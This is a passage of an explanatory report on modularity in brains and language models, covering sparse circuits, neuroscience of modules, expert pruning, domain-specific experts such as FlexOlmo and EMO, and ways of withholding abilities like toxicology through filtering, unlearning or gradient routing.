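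*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the work to single weights and can explain many more of them in sparse models than in dense ones. It also notes that one weight can take part in many circuits. Gao and Csordás both relied on learned masks, and *Sparse but Not Simpler* warns that circuits found this way can follow rules that the full model does not use.

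Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They hope to build sparse models about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 general model, or to use a sparse model to study a narrow but important behaviour of a larger model, such as deception.

For that second purpose, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small translators between their hidden states. When they changed the number representing the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. The sparse model can therefore help people interpret the dense one, though the dense model's weights remain as entangled as before.

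## Does the brain show that a general mind can be made of separable parts?

Ordinary training gives a network only a weak tendency to divide into separate parts, but evolution may have divided the brain more strongly. The human brain is generally intelligent, yet a stroke can take away a person's speech and leave their arithmetic intact. If human intelligence depends on parts that work separately, a machine's might too. Psychologists and neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether the mind has such parts, and much of the disagreement is about what counts as a part.

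### Fodor's modules

The philosopher Jerry Fodor set the terms of the debate in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He called a mental system a module if it had most of nine features to a considerable degree. The table simplifies them, based on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009).

| Feature | What it means |
|---|---|
| Domain specificity | It handles a narrow range of inputs, such as faces |
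| Mandatory operation | It runs whether or not the person wants it to |
| Limited central access | The person is aware of its result but not of the steps |
| Speed | It takes half a second or less |
| Informational encapsulation | It cannot use what the rest of the mind knows |
| Shallow outputs | Its results are simple, such as "dog" but not "proton" |
| Fixed neural architecture | It has its own circuits in the brain |
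| Specific breakdown | Damage impairs it in a typical way |
| Typical development | It appears on much the same schedule in all children |

Fodor considered encapsulation more or less essential. His standard example was the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length, one with ordinary arrowheads at its ends and the other with reversed ones. The line with reversed arrowheads looks longer, even after you have measured both. Your visual system apparently can't use what you know about the lines. An encapsulated system resembles a service that receives only the information it needs.

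Fodor thought that perception and language were modular but that central thought, which forms beliefs and makes decisions, was not. Anything a person knows may bear on a new belief. A doctor puzzled by a cough may find the cause when the patient mentions keeping pigeons. People also judge an explanation by how simple it is and how well it fits their other beliefs, which requires access to many of those beliefs. Fodor admitted that this was bad news for cognitive science, because scientists make progress by finding simple subsystems that behave in isolation much as they do as part of the whole. The hospital also needs such subsystems if it wants to test a part by itself. If Fodor was right, the kind of thinking that makes a model general is not modular.

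Even perception may be less isolated from the rest of the mind than the illusion suggests. When a cough replaces the first sound of a word ending in "-eel", people hear "wheel" in a sentence about an axle and "peel" in one about an orange. But other apparent effects on perception have turned out to be effects on judgement. In one experiment, people who threw a heavy ball at a target judged the target to be farther away than people who threw a light ball did. The difference disappeared when researchers asked them to report only how far away the target looked.

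### Modules for everything

Evolutionary psychologists extended the idea of modules to central thought, a view known as massive modularity. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued in 1992 that our ancestors repeatedly faced the same problems, such as finding food and mates. They reasoned that specialised systems solve such problems faster and more reliably, so natural selection would have produced a mind made of many such systems, like the blades of a Swiss Army knife. The philosopher Richard Samuels replied that a few general devices with a library of specialised programs might do just as well. A general language model that receives different instructions for each job is closer to Samuels's proposal than to massive modularity.

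Peter Carruthers, another philosopher, argued in 2006 that complex organisms can evolve only if selection can change their parts separately. His argument resembles Simon's story of the watchmakers and has a similar weakness, because real organisms have connections that cut across their parts. An animal can't change its number of lungs without changing other traits, because lung development depends on the processes that make the body symmetrical. Brain areas also tend to grow together, which makes it hard for selection to enlarge just one.

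Carruthers had to loosen the definition of a module to call central thought modular. His modules can use some outside information, but not all of it, and two modules can share parts. *The Modularity of Mind* had allowed neither. Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban went further in *Modularity in Cognition* (2006). They argued that critics who attacked Fodor's list had missed the point, because evolutionary psychologists used "module" to mean functional specialisation. By that definition, the Java expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B is probably a module, even if nobody can remove it cleanly. The weaker definition makes massive modularity more plausible, but it is of little use to the hospital.

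The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith thought that modules mostly form as children grow up. In *Beyond Modularity* (1992), she proposed that infants start with slight biases towards certain inputs, such as faces and speech, and that specialised systems develop gradually with use. Reading fits her account well. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have produced a reading module, yet literate adults have a patch of visual cortex that responds strongly to written words. Experts in a language model also acquire their roles through use, so her view gives developers who want different roles another reason to intervene early in training.

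### Evidence from damage and scans

Brain damage provides some of the oldest evidence for separate parts. People with prosopagnosia have great trouble recognising faces but may recognise most objects. A single system for both could still explain this, because faces may be harder to tell apart, so mild damage would affect them first. But in 1997 Morris Moscovitch and colleagues described a man, C.K., who recognised faces normally after a head injury but had great trouble recognising objects. A difference in difficulty can't explain both cases, since faces would have to be harder than objects for one patient and easier for the other. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of cases a double dissociation and have often taken it as a sign of two separate systems.

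Scans of healthy people also suggest that the brain has specialized parts. Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues (1997) showed people photographs while measuring blood flow in their brains. In 12 of 15 people, a patch on the underside of the brain, now called the fusiform face area, responded more to faces than to everyday objects. It also responded more to faces than to houses or hands, so it wasn't reacting to just any body part.

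Evelina Fedorenko, Michael Behr and Kanwisher (2011) found a similar division for language. They located each person's language areas by comparing the brain's response to sentences with its response to lists of made-up words. These areas hardly responded to arithmetic, memory tasks or music. In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues had reported evidence of the same division in three men with brain damage. The men could no longer use grammar to work out who did what to whom in a sentence, but they could still solve sums with brackets.

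Reasoning seems to be less divided by subject. In 2013, Fedorenko, John Duncan and Kanwisher gave people easier and harder versions of seven tasks, including arithmetic and remembering locations. In each person, largely the same patches at the front and top of the brain were more active during the harder versions across tasks. Neuroscientists call these patches the multiple-demand network. It serves many tasks, like the few experts in OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B that were used for nearly every exam subject. The network also supports Fodor's doubts about central thought, although people have another network that is especially active when they think about other people's beliefs. A person without a multiple-demand network would probably do badly at drug checking, billing and translation.

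### Reuse and recovery

Karl Lashley had reached almost the opposite conclusion in the 1920s. He trained rats to run mazes and removed pieces of their cortex, the brain's outer layer. The rats' performance afterwards depended mainly on how much cortex he had removed and very little on where. Critics pointed out that a rat can find its way by sight, smell or touch, so it can lose one sense and rely on the others, but a larger injury is likely to impair several. Lashley's results are therefore compatible with specialised areas. They also show that an ability can survive the loss of any one area that contributes to it, which makes the ability harder to remove.

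Michael Anderson argued in 2010 that the brain constantly reuses old circuits for new purposes. He compared well over a thousand brain-scan experiments from 11 fields, such as vision, language and mathematics, and found that a typical region of the cortex was active in experiments from nine of them. Broca's area, long associated with speech production, also takes part in recognising and imagining actions. The fusiform face area also responds to cars and birds in people who are experts on them. If Anderson is right, many brain areas are less like a complete service than like Parnas's module for storing lines, which several other modules call.

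The number of shared regions researchers find depends on their method. Anderson's regions were large, and his data combined people whose brains differ slightly in layout, so two neighbouring specialised areas could look like one shared area. Fedorenko avoided this problem by locating the language areas in each person separately, and much of the apparent overlap with other tasks disappeared. But her method starts by selecting the places that respond to language, so it can't show that most of the brain is divided into specialised areas.

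In children, other parts of the brain can also take over the functions of a missing part. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a hemisphere to treat severe epilepsy, and some children who have this operation early develop nearly normal abilities. Dorit Kliemann and colleagues (2019) scanned six adults who had lost a hemisphere this way in childhood. They found the usual networks in the remaining hemisphere, with stronger connections between networks than in other people. Language usually depends on the left hemisphere, but a child who loses it can develop language in the right. If a language model could recover like this, a developer might remove the experts that handle questions about poisons and find, after further training, that other experts had learned to answer them.

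### A double dissociation without modules

David Plaut showed in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995) that a double dissociation doesn't require two separate systems. Many people with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder, can read concrete words, such as "chair", better than abstract ones, such as "truth". In 1981, Elizabeth Warrington described a man with the opposite pattern. The obvious explanation for this double dissociation was that separate systems handle concrete and abstract words, and that each kind of patient had damage to a different one.

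Plaut examined a small neural network that he and Tim Shallice had trained to read 40 words, 20 concrete and 20 abstract. The network first turned a word's letters into a rough version of its meaning. A "clean-up" loop then moved this towards the nearest meaning the network had learned. Both kinds of word went through the same connections, but the concrete words had about 18 features of meaning each and the abstract words about five.

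Concrete words had more features, so the loop could repair their meanings more easily. When Plaut and Shallice damaged the connections from letters to meaning, the loop still corrected many concrete words, so the network did worse on abstract ones. But concrete words had also come to depend more on the loop during training, so severe damage to the loop affected them more than abstract words. The two kinds of damage produced a double dissociation in a network that had no part dedicated to either kind of word.

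Plaut also made many random lesions of the same size to the same set of connections. Their effects varied considerably, so a researcher who studied only the most striking cases could be misled about how the network was organised.

The same caution applies to ablations in language models. Suppose that switching off one group of experts harms drug checking more than translation, and switching off another does the reverse. The groups might be a drug checker and a translator. They might also carry out two steps that both jobs need to different degrees, such as looking up rare words and keeping track of word order. In that case, either group may fail when it runs alone, and a new kind of prescription may depend on the "translation" group. An ablation only measures how the chosen damage affects the tested abilities. But if the hospital only wants to remove an ability, a large and selective loss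 may be enough.

### Looking for brain networks in language models

Fedorenko's comparison of sentences with made-up words is what neuroscientists call a localizer. *The LLM Language Network* (2025) applied it to 18 language models. Switching off the units that responded most selectively to sentences made the models much worse at language tasks, while switching off the same number of random units did far less damage. Badr AlKhamissi, one of the researchers, told EPFL, his university in Switzerland, that this resembled a stroke in the language network, which can severely impair language and leave everything else intact. He also raised the untested possibility that a model that handles images, unlike such a patient, could lose the ability to identify objects or do mathematics along with its language units.

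The method worked less well for reasoning. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models and five that also process images. To find units for social reasoning, they compared stories about a person's outdated belief with stories about an outdated photograph. For mathematics, they compared hard and easy sums. Then they switched off the 1 per cent of units that had responded most strongly.

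Switching off the selected units did not do significantly more damage than switching off random units. On a set of competition maths problems, switching off the least active units did the most damage. The maths units mattered more than the social units for three tests of social reasoning. Activity was a poor guide to which units a task needed, just as how often an expert runs is a poor guide to which experts a task needs. The social localizer used only ten pairs of stories, so too little data may explain some of the failure.

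Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, got much clearer results by estimating each neuron's effect on the answer. They used pairs of nearly identical problems, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and calculated

importance = (z₁ − z₂) · g,

where z₁ and z₂ are the neuron's activity for the two problems, and g is how strongly the model's preference for the right answer changes with that activity. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the difference between the problems and also influences the answer. Han and colleagues did this for 46 tasks in six dense models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They sorted the tasks into language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, following the networks that neuroscientists have found in the brain.

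The researchers selected the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task. Two tasks in the same domain shared an average of 12.9 per cent of these neurons, compared with 3.0 per cent for two tasks in different domains. Arithmetic and computer code used many of the same neurons, which fits the brain, where both rely on the multiple-demand network. The researchers then replaced the activity of one task's top neurons with their activity on the other problem in a pair, and tested the model on the remaining tasks. The table shows the average loss of accuracy.

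| Neurons disturbed | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

These are some of the most selective ablations in any ordinary language model. Similar wording within a domain doesn't seem to explain them. GPT-2 can represent the meanings of the words but can't solve the reasoning tasks, and it separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

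Some researchers have suggested that the brain has specialised areas because activating few neurons at a time may save energy. Training doesn't penalise a language model for using many neurons, so Han and colleagues suggest that specialisation arises because it keeps different computations from interfering with one another. In 1991, Jacobs and colleagues gave the same reason for using separate experts.

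The losses also show that these neurons are far from being separate services. Disturbing the social neurons lowered the model's accuracy on other social tasks by less than a tenth, so most of the ability remained. The formal tasks include the same kinds of sum in digits and in words, which makes a large loss within that domain more likely. The "language" tasks mostly tested grammar, such as choosing "man" or "men". With the language neurons disturbed, the models made grammatical mistakes but could still read a question and reason about it, so they had not lost language in the sense that matters for a hospital translator.

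### Experts modelled on the brain

Developers can also try to build the brain's division into a model. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) started from small dense language models and made four copies of every layer, including its attention. They intended the copies to be experts in language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. The last corresponds to the brain's default mode network, which is active when people remember or daydream. In each layer, a router sends each token to one expert.

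They started with 3,055 worked examples in which GPT-4o had assigned each sentence to an expert, and trained each expert on its assigned tokens. Next they trained only the router on the same examples. Finally, they trained the whole model on 939,000 ordinary examples without those labels. The experts largely kept their roles during this stage, although nothing in the training required it. The model can fairly be compared to Karmiloff-Smith's infants, who have slight biases early on.

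Removing the logic expert caused a large drop in scores on two sets of maths problems, while removing the social expert slightly improved them. On broader exams, some groups of questions depended on one expert and others on several. At least for logic, these experts come closer to passing the removal test than ordinary experts do. But removing the language expert damaged performance on nearly everything, so a hospital could not withdraw it as it would withdraw a translation service.

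The researchers also tested single experts by removing the other three. When they asked an illogical question, the logic expert worked through it step by step and wrote a Python program, while the social expert answered with a reflective question. An expert can run alone because each is a copy of an entire layer, so one expert from every layer makes a complete network of the original size. However, the experts aren't isolated from one another, because each attends to all earlier tokens, including those that other experts processed.

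Dividing the model reduced its ability only slightly. With a base model of three billion weights, the divided model solved 57.2 per cent of school maths problems, and an undivided model trained on the same data solved 58.0 per cent. On a general exam, the divided model scored 45.4 per cent and the undivided one 48.6 per cent. A version with shared attention, as in ordinary mixture-of-experts models, did not develop the intended roles at this size, although a smaller one did. AlKhamissi and colleagues have not yet shown that the method works in models larger than three billion weights, a size that is very small by current standards.

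When the researchers applied the brain localizers to the finished models, the localizer for hard tasks mostly picked out units in the logic expert. The language localizer picked out the language expert in early layers but the world expert in later ones, and the social localizer worked poorly. The experts' names therefore describe their intended roles better than what they do in every layer.

A model can resemble several brain systems without having a separate part for each. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) uses "expert" to mean a variant of a whole model, made with an instruction or an adapter for one of six domains, such as numbers or social reasoning. The variants made with instructions share the same weights. Language models also predict activity in the human language network quite well, but *Dissociating language and thought in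 large language models* (2023) warns against treating this as a one-to-one correspondence. We can learn little from similar activity about whether the corresponding part could be removed.

### Brain areas as services

The brain is good evidence that a general intelligence can have specialised parts, but much weaker evidence that those parts can be separable. Natural selection acts on whole animals, so it doesn't favour brain areas for being able to work by themselves.

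Brain areas most resemble separable parts in their scope and removal. People can state roughly what the face area is for, and damage in the right place can end face recognition while leaving speech and memory intact. But a stroke rarely damages exactly one area, and in a child, other areas may take over the lost function.

Nobody can run or test the brain's face area on its own, and scanners measure it while the rest of the brain is working. A hemisphere is the largest piece of the cortex known to support a person's life by itself. It can do so because it has, or can develop, nearly all the networks of the whole cortex. In that respect it resembles a second copy of a general model more than a specialised service.

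Surgeons can't replace a brain area with a better one. They can replace some of what the inner ear does with a cochlear implant, which turns sound into electrical signals for the auditory nerve, but the brain usually needs months of practice to use the new signals well. By contrast, a hospital that uses separate AI services for billing and translation wouldn't expect to retrain the translation service after changing its billing supplier.

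The illusion with the two lines is the best evidence for limited information and for independence. Knowing the lines' true lengths doesn't change how they look, so a person can use a ruler to catch the mistake, though they have to read the ruler with the same eyes. Failures are harder to contain. A seizure that starts in one hemisphere can spread to the other through the thick bundle of fibres that connects them, and in severe epilepsy surgeons sometimes cut the bundle to stop the spread.

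## Can experts be trained to work without the rest of the model?

Engineers can easily delete experts from a language model and test how well it works without them. They usually delete experts to save memory. Ordinary models often still work after losing half of their experts, at least on the tasks that matter most to the engineer, but they fail after losing three quarters. Since 2021, several research teams have therefore trained models whose experts can work in smaller groups.

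### Deleting experts from an ordinary model

After this kind of deletion, known as expert pruning, the router chooses from the experts that remain. Attention and any shared experts stay as they were, as *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) notes. The hard part is deciding which experts to delete. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, gave expert i the score

Sᵢ = average of gᵢ(h) · ‖Eᵢ(h)‖ over the tokens sent to it,

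where gᵢ(h) is the share that the router assigns to the expert and ‖Eᵢ(h)‖ is the size of its output. Their method, REAP, deletes the experts with the lowest scores. The score therefore protects an expert that rarely runs but changes the hidden state a great deal when it does.

The method used to choose which experts to remove can decide whether the model still works. Lasby and colleagues removed half of the experts from Qwen3-Coder, a programming model with 480 billion weights. When they chose the experts using REAP, the model's average score on two sets of programming problems fell from 63.6 to 61.9 per cent. When they removed the experts that ran least often, it fell to 1 per cent.

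The sample text used for scoring matters just as much. When Lasby and colleagues scored experts on general web pages instead of code, the compressed models' programming results fell sharply, and several models scored zero. Some experts must therefore matter much more for code than for ordinary prose. But a model that keeps the experts that matter for code can still do other things, as the scores after removing half the experts show.

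| Model | Programming, before and after | Multiple-choice questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 55.8 → 54.1 | 72.1 → 50.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 63.6 → 61.9 | 75.0 → 69.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 63.1 → 62.4 | 78.0 → 64.3 |

General questions suffered more than programming in all three models, but Qwen3-Coder kept most of its ability to answer them.

Removing most of the experts does more damage. As a baseline for EMO, Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts per layer. For each exam subject, they kept only the experts to which the router gave the highest average probability on sample questions. Scores fell by about 10 points when they kept a quarter of the experts and by about 15 when they kept an eighth. The full model answered only 42.4 per cent of MMLU's four-choice questions correctly, so a loss of 15 points leaves it barely above the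 25 per cent expected from guessing. With eight experts per layer, the model answered a simple sum about hours of sleep by repeating the number 2005. A more elaborate way of choosing experts helped only when many remained.

One reason may be that whole experts are too coarse a unit. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* found that the neurons for each domain are spread over many experts. It also tested deleting the least important neurons, whichever experts they were in. With three quarters of the neurons left, six models kept 91 to 98 per cent of their performance on average. On one of them, GLM-4.7-Flash, this method beat REAP by a modest 2.9 points. Deleting neurons this way makes the model smaller, but it doesn't create parts that anyone could use separately.

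### One expert for each kind of text

Developers can instead decide before training which expert learns what. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained small language models on eight kinds of text, including medical papers, court opinions and product reviews. They replaced every feed-forward block with eight experts, one for each kind of text, and used each document's label to choose which expert ran. All the documents still used the same attention layers and embedding table.

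They then deleted one expert at a time and compared the result with a model that had never seen that expert's kind of text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Text | With its expert | Without its expert | Model that never saw such text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
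| Average of all eight | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

Deleting an expert had nearly the same effect as never training on its text. For medical papers, though, about a third of the improvement from training on them remained. Some of it may be in the attention layers, which had also learned from those papers. For this reason, Gururangan and colleagues warned that they could not guarantee full forgetting.

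The labels were also too rigid. In the largest model, using one expert per document gave worse predictions than a dense model for news, Reddit comments and general web pages. These sources overlap with others, so a separate expert misses what it could have learned from the other sources. Blending the experts according to how likely the text was to belong to each kind improved predictions on average, but it requires several experts for a single text.

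In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) also did without shared layers. They trained one model on mixed text, copied it, and continued training each copy on a different kind of text. Each copy is a complete language model that people can run, test or delete by itself, much like an AI service. Deleting a copy also removes everything learned from its text, as long as the original model had not trained on such text before it was copied. A collection of 64 copies predicted text about as well as a single model trained with 2.5 times as much computation. For text of an unknown kind, however, the system has to run several complete models and average their predictions.

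In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) combined separately trained models into one network. They made three copies of Meta's Llama 2 and trained one each on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. They then used the feed-forward blocks of the copies and the original as experts, averaged all the other weights, and trained the whole model on all the data so that a router could learn to use the experts. The combined model averaged 47.9 across a range of tests, compared with 44.5 for a dense model trained on the same data and 43.4 for averaging the predictions of the two most suitable separate models.

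The joint training weakened the link between experts and subjects. The router mostly sent school maths problems to the code expert and the original general one. A hospital that deleted the mathematics expert from such a model could not assume that the model would lose the ability to do arithmetic, or that it would keep that ability if the code expert were deleted instead.

### Experts from separate data owners

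Joint training also requires collecting all the data in one place, and a hospital usually cannot hand over its patient records. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) presents a model to which each data owner can contribute an expert without sharing the data.

Each owner starts from the same public model, which has seven billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens of web text. The owner copies its feed-forward blocks and trains only the copies. The original blocks run alongside them as a second expert, and training leaves both the original blocks and the attention layers unchanged. Every new expert therefore learns to work with the same fixed model, which keeps experts from different owners compatible. When the researchers instead trained each expert alone, the combined model's average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

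The router needs its own solution, because normally it learns by comparing all the experts on all the data. In FlexOlmo, each owner supplies the row of router weights for its own expert. The row starts as

r = average of E(d) over sample documents d,

where E is an existing program that turns a document into a list of numbers. The owner then adjusts the row while training the expert. To combine the experts, the developers simply stack the rows. They also lower each new expert's score by a small amount, because it has competed only with the public expert during training and now has to compete with all the others. A short additional round of router training, on public text that resembles the private data, is optional and raised the average to 47.8.

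Shi and colleagues compared the result with ordinary joint training, using the public data and three other collections: mathematics, code and educational text.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo with four experts | 47.8 |
| Joint training, equal computation, half the data | 46.3 |
| Joint training, equal data, twice the computation | 51.5 |

The model with separately trained experts scored 3.7 points lower than a model trained on the same data, but no lower than one trained with the same amount of computation.

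In a larger version of FlexOlmo with eight experts, removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news and hardly affected unrelated tasks. A newspaper could withdraw its archive completely this way, because no other weights learned from it, but the model would still be able to write news. The public model, whose training text excluded news articles, scored 76.0 for news writing by itself, compared with 80.7 for the full model.

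Contributing an expert also reveals a little of its training data. When given the first 32 tokens of documents from the mathematics collection, FlexOlmo reproduced the continuation almost exactly for 0.7 per cent of them, compared with 0.1 per cent for the public model. Shi and colleagues advise owners of sensitive data to train with formal privacy protection, which a hospital would certainly need.

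Freezing the common layers hindered the later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) describes an expert trained to call external software. With the embedding table and output layer frozen, it scored 20.3 on that task, barely above the 19.6 of a model without the training. It scored 46.4 when training could change those layers. For reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, the researchers had to let the attention layers change too. When they combined the experts, they averaged the different versions of these common layers.

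The finished model had a general expert and one each for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. It scored 49.1 on average, compared with 50.5 for a dense model retrained on everything. Replacing the code expert with a better one raised the code score by 16.5 points and changed the other scores by less than two points. But the model needed most of its experts for every token. When only two of the five could run, its mathematics score fell from 56.2 to 23.4. The mathematics and general experts had scored 55.8 together before the merger, so the router was probably choosing the wrong pair.

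### A pool of experts for each document

All these methods depend on people naming the domains, but EMO uses only the boundaries between documents. Tokens in the same document usually concern the same subject, so Wang and colleagues routed all the tokens in each training document to experts from one limited pool.

In each layer, the router first calculates its usual probabilities for every token. The pool D consists of the d experts with the highest average:

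D = top d of (1/T) Σ pₜ

Here T is the number of tokens in the document and pₜ is the router's list of probabilities for token t. Each token then uses its highest-scoring experts within the pool.

Suppose that a document has two tokens, the pool holds two of four experts, and each token uses one.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Second token | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
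| Average | 0.30 | 0.325 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

A and B have the highest averages and form the pool. The first token still uses A. The second token would have used C, but C is outside the pool, so it uses B. Over many documents, training therefore favours groups of experts that can together handle all of a certain kind of document.

The size of the pool varies at random from one document to the next, between eight experts and all 127 that the router can choose from. In shorter trial runs with a fixed pool of 32, the model did best with exactly 32 experts, answering 36.6 per cent of MMLU's questions correctly, compared with 33.6 per cent when it used all of them. With random pool sizes, it scored 37.0 per cent with 32 experts and 38.1 per cent with all of them. EMO also needs load balancing over large batches, since balancing over small ones would conflict with restricting each document to a pool.

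The main EMO model has 14 billion weights, of which one billion are active for each token. Each layer has 127 experts plus one shared expert. Wang and colleagues trained it on a trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a final stage. They trained the ordinary model the same way for comparison. To build a subset for a subject, they again kept the experts with the highest average probabilities on sample questions, and as few as five questions were enough. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without further training.

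| Model and experts kept per layer | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, all 128 | 42.4 | 19.3 | 13.9 |
| EMO, all 128 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| EMO, 64 | 42.5 | 18.2 | 11.0 |
| EMO, 32 | 41.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 |
| EMO, 16 | 39.9 | 16.6 | 12.2 |
| EMO, 8 | 36.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 |

EMO lost about 1 point when limited to a quarter of its experts and about 3 when limited to an eighth, compared with 10 and 15 for the ordinary model. The full EMO model was slightly worse than the ordinary one on most tests. Besides school maths and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it scored 0.8 points lower on a group of nine multiple-choice tests and 1.8 points lower on five tests that require written answers.

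Low scores make the losses look smaller than they are. Guessing already gives 25 per cent on MMLU, so a fall from 42.8 to 39.9 removes about a sixth of the model's lead over guessing. The maths scores were too low to reveal much until some additional training on example problems raised them. The full model then solved 27.8 per cent and the subset with 16 experts solved 28.3 per cent, so the subset seems to have kept what was needed for maths.

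In the shorter runs, subsets of EMO also matched or beat small models trained from scratch to fit in the same memory. A hospital with a modest computer might therefore do better running a quarter of a large model than a small model trained separately.

ModuleFormer, a 2023 model, had the same aim. Its training strengthened the statistical link between tokens and experts, but its developers compared it only with dense models. Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce it, and their version did no better than an ordinary mixture-of-experts model and got much worse when run with less than 40 per cent of its experts. EMO's results are stronger, but they come from a model that has about a two-hundredth of Kimi K3's weights and gets most school maths problems wrong. Larger models may divide subjects among their experts differently, since they hold more information on each subject and have more experts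 to spread it over.

### From prepositions to subjects

To see how tokens were divided among the experts, Wang and colleagues took the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents and grouped them into 32 clusters with similar router probabilities. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, then named the clusters. The ordinary model's clusters included prepositions, proper names and definite articles, so each document's tokens were scattered over many clusters. EMO's clusters included health and medicine, US politics and elections, and reviews of films, music and books, and most of a document's tokens fell into the same cluster.

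An expert for prepositions is useful in an ordinary model because every text contains prepositions and the model can use the expert for any of them. In EMO, the model couldn't use that expert for a document whose pool left it out, so each group of experts probably has to process prepositions itself or leave them to the shared expert.

The pool rule encourages a document's tokens to use the same experts, whatever the document is about. Different documents on similar subjects also use similar experts, which is more informative because the rule does not require it. Using 20 million web pages in 24 categories, Wang and colleagues measured how similarly the router treated each pair of categories, with 1 meaning identically. Most pairs scored above 0.6 in the ordinary model but below 0.4 in EMO, although EMO's router still treated related categories similarly. The separation was clearest in the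 later layers and weak in the early ones, which seem to do work that all subjects need.

An existing model can acquire some of this structure late in training. Wang and colleagues took the ordinary model, already trained on a trillion tokens, and applied the pool rule only in the final stage. With 32 experts per layer, the adapted model scored 38.8 per cent on MMLU, compared with 41.4 for EMO. With all its experts, the adapted model scored 42.3. The final stage used a twentieth as much text as the main one, so developers who have already trained a large model might not have to start again.

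### What a medical subset contains

A subset of EMO's experts works almost as well without the rest of the model. Google's earlier task-routed translation models could also be separated this way, without any loss, but they needed a label for the target language. A hospital could install just the medical quarter of EMO's experts on its own computer and test the exact network it will use. The results might not apply to the full model, where the router chooses from four times as many experts.

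Besides medical experts, the subset needs EMO's shared expert and common layers, such as attention, which were trained on every subject. A hospital that ran separate subsets for translation, drug checking and billing would have three copies of those layers and of any faults in them.

Jobs that do not match a single subject are also a problem. MMLU and MMLU-Pro each have an "other" category for questions that fit nowhere else, which Wang and colleagues left out of their averages. Subsets of eight or 32 experts did worse on it than small models trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues take this as further evidence that EMO's abilities are localised, since no small group of experts covers a mixture of subjects. Checking a prescription takes more than medical knowledge, so it may have more in common with "other" than with the health category.

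Subsets for different subjects must also overlap. The MMLU results cover 16 subjects, and each of the larger subsets keeps about a quarter of the experts, so an average expert belongs to about four subsets. Deleting the medical subset from the full model would remove experts that other subjects use.

Wang and colleagues suggest that operators could switch off the experts for gambling in products for children, or restrict those for biomedical knowledge that someone might misuse. They tested each subset of experts only on the subject they had chosen it for. A subset that answers medical questions well might also answer many questions about law or poisons, because the researchers selected experts that were useful in medicine, whether or not they were also useful elsewhere.

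## Can an ability be withheld by switching off one part?

The hospital could keep knowledge of lethal doses from its billing clerks, but not from its pharmacists, by giving the clerks a separate model that never learned toxicology. The clerks could not get the knowledge out of that model however they worded their questions. Wang and colleagues did not test whether deleting some of EMO's experts would give the same protection.

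The standard way to produce a model without toxicology knowledge is data filtering, in which developers remove the relevant texts before training. Each filtered model has one fixed capability profile, the set of abilities it is meant to have, so every profile needs its own training run. Four sensitive subjects that can each be present or absent give 2⁴ = 16 profiles, and few developers could afford to train a large model 16 times.

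Filtering also requires finding the texts to remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that caught 98 per cent of hazardous biology texts, but more than half of the texts it flagged were harmless. Using it meant discarding over 8 per cent of the training data.

Unlearning takes much less computation. Developers train a finished model a little further so that it does badly on the chosen subject. But this often hides the knowledge more than it removes it, and brief training on the subject can bring it back.

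### Choosing which weights learn

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed controlling where a network stores knowledge while it is still learning. In its simplest form, their method changes each weight w by the rule

w ← w − η · m · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is how much the prediction error L changes with the weight, η is the size of the training step, and m is a number the developers choose for each combination of weight and text. In ordinary training, m is always 1. To confine virology to a few neurons, developers set m to 0 for all the other weights whenever the text is about virology. Those weights still help predict the text, but training on it doesn't change them. Gradient routing controls which weights are updated, unlike the router in a mixture-of-experts model, which selects the weights that run.

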